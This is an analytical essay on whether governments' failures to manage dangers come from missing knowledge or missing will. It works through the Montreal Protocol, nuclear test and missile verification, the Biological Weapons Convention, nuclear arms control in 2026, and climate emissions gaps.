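In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by 1998. Scientists did not firmly attribute the hole to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Within about a decade of the treaty, world CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

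People still disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol succeeded more because of cheap substitutes or because of its design. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) stresses the interests of the United States, for which cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if it acted alone. It also says that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. This fits the theory that treaties succeed mainly when they require little more of countries than they would have done anyway.

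Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, believed that the treaty itself had pushed industry to find alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. Eugenie Dugoua (2021) tested this in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. To separate the treaty's effect from general growth in chemical research, she compared these counts with those for air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method, which combines several comparison chemicals to get a closer match, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

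Patents on the substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Dugoua argues that if companies had found the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty created a market, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Chemists had known most of the promising molecules for decades, some since the 1930s, but industry lacked tests of their toxicity, cheap ways to produce them, and equipment that could use them.

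The patent record makes it unlikely that companies already had finished substitutes for CFCs, at least for refrigeration and foams. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because news of the ozone hole arrived at nearly the same time. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure could explain the rise and found a similar rise for substitutes that were never used in consumer products. But the news could also have led companies to expect stricter laws with or without a treaty. Just after scientists confirmed the cause of the hole, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The published version of the study, Dugoua (2025), still concludes that the treaty increased innovation.

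Sunstein and Dugoua may both be largely right. American self-interest helps explain why the first, modest agreement was possible. In this case better governance produced the technology, because that agreement gave companies a reason to invent. Their inventions made deeper cuts cheaper, and governments then agreed to those cuts.

Members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and threatened to ban trade in products made with CFCs, which made membership more attractive. For example, if joining costs a country 3 more than it gains from its own cuts, and each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 1, then an outsider facing two members loses only 2 and stays out. If there are four members, it loses 4 and does better to join, which increases the losses of the countries still outside. The restrictions turn a free-riding problem into a coordination game.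 Barrett and Dannenberg's students played such a game successfully when they knew the threshold, but under the treaty, countries didn't have to know exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take.

The other feature was help for poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries also agreed to a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by 1992. The fund settled a dispute over who should pay, which neither the trade restrictions nor the science would have settled fairly.

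### Nuclear tests and missiles

Arms agreements depend heavily on verification. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were relatively easy to detect because they release radioactive debris that drifts across borders. In 1949, American aircraft collected debris that revealed the first Soviet test. Underground tests were harder to detect because from a distance they can look like earthquakes.

Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. As a result, when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong fast waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion usually produces weaker slow waves along the surface. Earthquakes also often start far deeper than anyone can drill. Small events are harder to identify because their signals may disappear into the background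 noise.

In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 land stations, with some inspections on the ground, could police a ban on nuclear tests down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, new data from American tests showed that underground explosions gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed and would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes. American physicists also calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavern. This new knowledge made an agreement harder to reach because it revealed ways to cheat.

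The remaining disagreement was about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three, which it regarded as a concession because it saw inspectors as spies. The two sides never agreed on a number. That summer they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could check compliance from outside each other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests.

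The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China didn't sign it and continued testing in the open air for years. It did much less to restrain the arms race, since the superpowers moved their tests underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests partly because they were hard to verify, but probably also because military leaders on both sides wanted to keep developing weapons. Doubts about seismology gave opponents of a full ban a respectable argument. Seismology then improved a great deal, partly because the United States paid for a worldwide network of instruments in the 1960s, but underground testing continued. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, with plans for more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories.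 The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Critics there doubted that the ban could be verified, but they also worried about keeping American warheads reliable without tests. In 2006 the monitoring network, still unfinished, detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of around a kiloton or less.

Better data settled one dispute over nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They had partly misread the seismic signals, because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990. The measurements helped, but they were possible only because Soviet leaders let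 foreign scientists in, which they had refused to do for decades.

Satellites had a similar effect on agreements about missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Spy satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Fearon thinks private information of this kind, such as the size of a rival's arsenal, can lead to war, and the photographs revealed it without anyone needing to trust a rival's word.

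The first agreements limiting long-range missiles followed in 1972. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its weapons from them. The agreements limited only what satellites could count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the agreements limited launchers and not warheads, and the number of warheads grew.

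Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each country watching on the other's territory. This became possible because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev decided to accept inspections that his predecessors had rejected, not because of a new invention.

### A ban without inspections

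President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it in a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspections, so governments had agreed to a ban they couldn't check. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

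The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The truth came out slowly, through defectors from 1989 onwards and an admission by President Boris Yeltsin in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme also turned smallpox into a weapon while the Soviet government was supplying vaccine to eradicate the disease.

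Alibek also said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. If their disbelief was typical, the lack of verification did harm even though the United States was keeping its promise, because it had no convincing way to show that it was.

Inspections might have helped, but biology is unusually hard to inspect. A vat that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours and regrow it later. British and American experts visited Soviet sites in 1991, after the first defection, and saw equipment that looked suspicious, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for it. Governments negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The second objection was political, but the first was about capability,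 and a better method of detection would have weakened it.

### How long tools waited

In several of these cases, a working tool existed for more than a decade before governments fully used it, but governments agreed to the ozone treaty and the biological weapons ban before the necessary tools existed.

| Danger | Tool that made action cheap or checkable | Agreement or programme | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
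| Smallpox | Freeze-dried vaccine on a commercial scale, mid-1950s | Funded campaign, 1967 | About 12 years |
| CFCs in sprays | Pump sprays, available when the danger became known in 1974 | National bans, 1977–78 | 3 to 4 years |
| CFCs in refrigerators and foams | Practical substitutes, mostly after 1987 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Agreement came first |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Detection of radioactive debris, 1949 | Test ban, 1963 | 14 years |
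| Long-range missiles | Satellite photographs, 1960 | Limits on launchers, 1972 | 12 years |
| Biological weapons | No reliable way to check | Convention, 1972 | Agreement came first |

The gaps support the weak claim that governments leave useful measures unused. They count against the strong claim, because most of the agreements would have been much harder to reach without the tool. Governments limited the missiles that satellites could count and the tests that they could detect from abroad, while the ban with no means of checking compliance failed to stop the largest programme of its kind.

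How much blame governments deserve for the delay in eradicating smallpox depends on when the tools to do it became available. Ring vaccination can be dated to its use in Leicester in the nineteenth century, or to the 1960s, when health officials learned how well it would work in poor countries. People who know that eradication succeeded will tend to choose the earlier date and blame governments for all the delay that followed.

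These cases are also few, and most are famous because they went at least partly well, so they are weak evidence of how often governments succeed. Nobody can rerun them either. In Benedick's account of the Montreal negotiations, which Dugoua retells, the negotiators had some luck. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled opponents in his own administration, and Britain, the main European opponent of regulation, gave up the presidency of the European Community at a helpful moment. Without those accidents, the same science might have led to a weaker or later treaty.

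The successes also depended on being able to try again after a failure. Bangladesh stopped smallpox in 1970, when it was still East Pakistan, then had to start again in 1972 after refugees brought the disease back. The first ozone treaty was too weak, and governments strengthened it twice within five years. Neither danger was likely to end humanity while governments learned from their mistakes.

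## The record on nuclear war

A large nuclear war would leave governments little chance to learn from the mistake. The attacks could kill hundreds of millions of people, and smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, and few expect it to kill everyone, but it is the main reason to treat nuclear war as an existential risk.

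The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use was about 130 higher than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). That number has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

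### Measures that need no invention

Governments have known for decades about measures that would lower the risk of nuclear war and require no new technology. In late 2026 they were making full use of few of them.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on American and Russian arsenals | Expired in February, with no talks on a replacement |
| Exchanging data on those arsenals | Stopped in 2023 |
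| Hotlines between leaders | Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but some nuclear rivals have little direct contact |
| More time for leaders to decide | No agreement, and over 2,000 warheads on high alert |
| Ratifying the 1996 test ban | Not in force, because nine necessary states have not ratified it |

Arsenal limits are the clearest case, because the two largest nuclear powers had already operated under them for years. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each deploy at most 1,550 long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the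 first time since 1972.

President Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that he never formally replied. He had already told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). Russia says it will stay within the old limits for as long as the United States does.

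The US government wants a new treaty that also includes China and covers Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. The presidents also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same countries had said this in 2022, with stronger words about disarmament.

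Talks among a much larger group of countries also failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, commits most of them not to acquire nuclear weapons and commits five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its members meet to review it about every five years, and the 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran, which the United States and Israel had recently attacked, refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on the war with Iran, but also on the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

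*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, though rivals, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, so they could evidently coordinate when they wanted the same thing. Earlier versions had mentioned a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and human control over them.

Spending is evidence of political will that doesn't depend on how the talks turned out. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites an official estimate that American nuclear forces could cost over $95 billion a year. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had converted to comply with New START. Meanwhile, the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government cut funding for offices that would help carry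 out a new agreement.

### Did the limits work?

Critics of New START deny that the treaty was working when the United States gave it up. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that Russia had violated it for years, refused inspections in 2022, and then offered to keep the limits without verification. The American government found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, though it saw no large-scale breach. Albertson (2026) thinks a new treaty with Russia should focus on inspections and sharing information rather than numerical limits.

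Other opponents say the treaty kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). If that means the United States needs at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants at least as many as the United States, no limits can satisfy both countries unless China has no warheads. With 1,550 Russian warheads and 600 Chinese ones, the United States would want 2,150. Russia would then want 2,150 too, and the United States would want 2,750.

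A cleverer negotiator couldn't find numbers that meet both demands, because none exist. One government would have to adopt a different goal, such as having enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, regardless of how many its rivals had. Better analysis might persuade it that this was enough, but generals and voters who care about being ahead might still object.

Limits also matter because the two countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that these arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry. It considers this very unlikely, but the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. A government that can't inspect its rival's arsenal may prepare for the worst case, and its preparations would alarm the rival.

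### The unfinished test ban

The comprehensive test ban has succeeded in practice but has not become law. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia alerta para preparativos dos EUA para retomar testes nucleares* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes the foreign ministry's count of 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. But the ban can't enter into force until 44 listed countries have all ratified it, and nine haven't, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

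In late 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department tests warheads, so it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. By October 2026 no country was openly breaking the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but the United States had accused China and Russia of very small secret tests. Russia says it will respond if the United States tests.

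The United States has a selfish reason to keep the ban. It carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it already has more test data than anyone else. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the country resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up.

The dispute over secret tests also reflects a real gap in the ability to detect them. American officials say China set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. Inspectors could also visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once the treaty is in force, so the failure to ratify helps preserve the uncertainty that opponents cite against it.

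### Minutes to decide

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

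The technical error was a failure of capability that better sensors or software could have prevented. Petrov's judgement was good, but he later said he had been far from certain. Soviet policy made the faulty reading potentially catastrophic, because leaders were prepared to consider launching before incoming warheads landed. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and detecting it, assessing the warning and sending an order use up much of that time. Petrov couldn't have started a war himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing one.

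On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled an American missile launched from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear attack. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket wasn't heading for them. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

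Russia's radar worked properly in 1995, but someone had failed to pass on a message, and the Russians had only minutes to work out what it had detected. How seriously Yeltsin considered retaliating is disputed, but relations with the United States were friendly at the time, which must have helped. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warnings of missile launches. It never opened, partly because the two governments couldn't settle questions of tax and legal liability.

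A hypothetical example shows why friendly relations matter. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being right. In a severe crisis, when the chance of a real attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 50% chance of being right. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to 91%. Leaders would face fewer false alarms but would be more likely to act on the ones that remained.

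A government could give its leaders more time to decide, without any new sensors, by taking missiles off high alert or by deciding never to launch on the basis of a warning alone. This is easier for a country with submarines hidden at sea, since it can absorb an attack and still retaliate. Supporters of high alert reply that land-based missiles would be vulnerable if nobody could launch them in time, and that two countries that had stood down their missiles might race to make them ready again in a crisis. These are reasonable objections to standing missiles down unilaterally or without verification, but they aren't reasons for countries to withhold early-warning data from each other.

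Hotlines are also inexpensive, but they only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a nuclear crisis, AI advice might help leaders make better use of a few minutes, although most evidence about how AI models behave in such crises comes from simulations. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear command systems still use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance and training, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

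### A risk taken on purpose

Defenders of nuclear deterrence think governments understand the danger of nuclear weapons and accept it because fear of retaliation prevents war between great powers. On this view, keeping the weapons is not a governance failure, because it results from neither ignorance nor poor coordination. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, though only nine own them.

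The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war, despite decades of hostility, and nuclear weapons are a plausible reason. But 81 years without a nuclear war between great powers are weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would still have been 44%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 8%. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is also hard to interpret. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent it, and India attacked bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both countries took steps to avoid escalation.

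Deterrence must also prevent many wars to make up for the harm done if it fails. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1% chance each year of a great-power war that killed 50 million people, or an average of 500,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.1% but the war would kill 2 billion, the average would rise to 2 million. To break even, deterrence would have to make war 40 times rarer rather than ten. Nobody knows the true numbers, and a defender of nuclear weapons could choose ones that favour them. But existential security requires the risk to stay low for centuries, and even a 0.1% yearly chance of war would add up over that time.

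Fearon's commitment problem supports part of the case for deterrence. Two countries might both prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but neither could be sure that the other wouldn't secretly rebuild them. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia later invaded despite its assurance. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so it's unclear whether keeping them would have protected it, but other governments have reason to remember the invasion when asked to disarm.

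The argument justifies keeping enough weapons to retaliate. It is a much weaker justification for having thousands of them, putting them on high alert or refusing to exchange data. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an interview for Russian state media, a Russian military analyst insists that the arsenal must stay ready for combat. He also says that Russia is willing to negotiate a new treaty with mutual inspections.

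### What inspectors can't yet check

Some agreements that governments say they want would need better technology. New START limited long-range weapons, which sit on large missiles, submarines and bombers that satellites can find. The United States now wants to limit all Russian warheads, including short-range ones that Russia can keep in storage. An inspector would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works, because governments closely guard warhead designs.

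In 2014, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. An inspector fires neutrons through an object at a set of detectors. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to one detector, the owner secretly starts that detector at 700, and sets the others in the same way, so that each should finish at 1,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake would give different readings unless the owner had adjusted the detectors to suit it. To guard against this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An owner who cheats has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one test, but less than a 0.1% chance of escaping it in ten.

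Physicists have tested this method on simple metal objects. The two sides would still need to agree on the genuine warhead, and the method can't find warheads that a country has hidden. Solving these problems would help with a treaty that the United States is asking for, so extra intelligence could make a real difference here. In 2023, a commission appointed by the US Congress called for more research on verification.

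Technology could also make up for some lost trust. The Federation of American Scientists thinks American, Russian and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon, and suggests that governments could agree to count missile launchers and bombers by satellite instead. Better image analysis, including by AI, would make this more reliable. The governments would still have to agree on limits to verify.

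### When better sensing makes war more tempting

Satellites used to count missiles under a treaty can also locate them for an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being unable to destroy all of the other's weapons at once, and countries protect theirs partly by hiding them in submarines or moving them on trucks. If sensors and software became good enough to track these weapons, a surprise attack might succeed.

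Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. The attacker may also have a missile defence that stops 80% of the warheads fired back.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of launchers that survive | Chance of no retaliation, without missile defence | Chance of no retaliation, with missile defence |
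|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost zero | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 90% |

Raising a sensor's effectiveness from 90% to 99% increases an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from almost nothing to better than even. With missile defence, even the 90% sensor is dangerous. This is part of why China and Russia worry about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, even though its purpose is defensive.

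Few leaders would risk losing a city on odds like these, and real launchers might be harder to find than the model assumes. The United States and Russia each have far more than 50 warheads to retaliate with, many of them on submarines. But the danger grows even if the weaker country merely fears an attack. It could build more warheads, keep them on higher alert or plan to launch at the first warning, any of which would make an accidental war more likely or more destructive. In Fearon's model, a large advantage to striking first also narrows the range of peaceful deals.

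China may be moving in this direction. It has about 620 warheads and has traditionally stored them apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, is developing an early-warning system, and may now keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. These steps would make its arsenal harder to destroy in a surprise attack. They could also leave a third large nuclear power with only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

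More capability can therefore make war more or less likely. Sensors that count empty silos or help identify false alarms reduce the risk, while sensors that track submarines may increase it. Governments could agree to allow the first kind and restrict the second, but each would find it very hard to verify that its rivals had stopped listening for its submarines.

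## The record on climate change

Secrecy is a much smaller obstacle to a climate agreement than to nuclear disarmament, because governments can check each other's carbon emissions much more easily than they can find each other's submarines. The United States has stopped reporting its emissions to the UN, but in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* the Norwegian researcher Robbie Andrew explains that outsiders can get "pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide figures from energy data. Emissions from farming and land use are harder to estimate.

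Climate change is also a less direct threat to humanity's survival. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000. Most of the evidence concerns warming of 2°C to 3°C, which would kill many people but is very unlikely to end humanity. Cutting emissions reduces both the likely harm and the small chance of something much worse.

### The gap between pledges and targets

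In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions these pledges would allow and the emissions that would meet the target.

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

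| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The emissions gap in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes for the 2°C target and 16 billion for 1.5°C. If countries keep their pledges, warming will reach about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

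Under the previous benchmark for 1.5°C, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the UNEP report, warns that the smaller gap under the new benchmark is not a sign of progress. The new benchmark lets warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before falling, whereas the old one kept it close to 1.5°C throughout, which is no longer possible.

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. Projections have since fallen, but most of the improvement came early. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out.

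### Two conferences and a withdrawal

Countries were due to submit stronger pledges in 2025. UNEP's director said the new pledges "barely move the needle", as Tandon and Keating (2025) report in *UNEP*. At the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, that November, more than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil producers and others resisted, and the final agreement didn't mention fossil fuels directly.

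The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed pact, which had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained that it offered too little money.

Observers disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, point to the EU's threat to walk out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* blames rich countries over money and oil states over fossil fuels. On either account, the conflict was largely about who would gain and who would lose. An obvious compromise would trade more money for poorer countries for stronger language on fossil fuels,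 but oil exporters would lose from that language however much poorer countries received, and rich governments would have to find the money.

About 80 countries went ahead without everyone's consent and signed up to a target of getting 35% of the energy consumers use from electricity by 2035, up from a little over 20% today. The conference also settled 36 smaller matters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

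The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It is also leaving the 1992 treaty underlying the agreement, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has done this. The UNEP report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. The Trump administration has also cancelled $4 billion promised to a fund for poorer countries, and in 2025 it threatened tariffs against governments that supported a deal on shipping emissions.

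Several experts told Carbon Brief that formally leaving the treaty would make little practical difference, because the United States had already stopped taking part. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the climate negotiations, thinks that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have been a serious threat, but that the move to clean energy is now too far advanced to reverse.

The United States comes close to a test of how much governance matters when knowledge stays the same. Under President Joe Biden, the country promised to halve its emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. His successor had the same scientists and slightly better technology, but abandoned the promise. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, the largest increase of any country, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

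### What existing technology could do

In an Associated Press story about the UNEP report, the climate scientist Adelle Thomas said, "We have the tools to do it." The numbers for the next decade mostly support her claim.

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, estimated that measures available across the economy at $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut emissions in 2030 by at least half from their 2019 level. Measures costing less than $20 a tonne made up more than half of that cut, and some would save money. Solar and wind power offered the largest low-cost cuts.

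Half of 2019 emissions is about 30 billion tonnes a year, which is more than the cut of about 26 billion tonnes needed by 2035 to return to 1.5°C. If half of that cut costs $20 a tonne and the other half costs $100, the total is about $1.6 trillion a year, or between 1% and 2% of world output. The real cost could be lower, since both prices are upper limits. But the IPCC assumed that countries would start in the early 2020s, so this calculation assumes that they could cut as much between now and 2035 as they could have by 2030.

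The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reached a similar conclusion in its 2023 *Net Zero Roadmap*. The roadmap modelled a path to zero net emissions from energy by 2050. More than 80% of the cuts needed by 2030 came from renewables, efficiency, electrification and lower methane emissions, using technology already available. By 2050, however, about 35% of the cuts came from technology not yet on the market. Friedman's diagnosis of a "willpower problem" therefore fits the next ten years much better than the decades after.

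The IEA estimated that clean energy would need about $4.5 trillion of investment a year by the early 2030s. The world invested about $2.2 trillion in 2025. The extra cost of switching to clean energy is smaller than the total investment, because someone who builds a solar farm no longer has to buy coal.

Borrowing is an obstacle for poorer countries because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. A 25-year loan at 5% interest requires yearly payments of about 7% of the sum borrowed. At 12%, a rate that developers in a risky country might face, the payments rise to nearly 13%, so the same panels cost 80% more a year to finance. A guarantee from a richer government could reduce that difference without any new technology.

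### What still needs invention

Clean electricity alone can't eliminate emissions from cement production. Cement makers heat limestone until it releases carbon dioxide, and this reaction accounts for more than half of the industry's emissions. They can capture the gas and bury it, but this is expensive. A plant at Brevik in Norway began doing so on an industrial scale in 2025, and the Norwegian government paid most of the cost. The plant captures about 400,000 tonnes a year, around half of its emissions.

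Steel is closer to a solution. Most steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore, but hydrogen also works, as a Swedish pilot plant showed in 2021. Clean hydrogen remains expensive, though. If the resulting steel cost $200 more per tonne, a car containing a tonne of it would cost only $200 more. Drivers would barely notice, but a steelmaker selling to price-conscious customers could go bankrupt. Clean steel is held back partly by the need for further invention and partly by the lack of rules that apply to every competitor.

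Long flights need a much better fuel or battery. A kilogram of jet fuel holds roughly 40 to 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of today's batteries. Airlines can burn fuel made from waste oil or captured carbon, but it made up less than 1% of the fuel they used in 2025 and cost at least twice as much as ordinary jet fuel.

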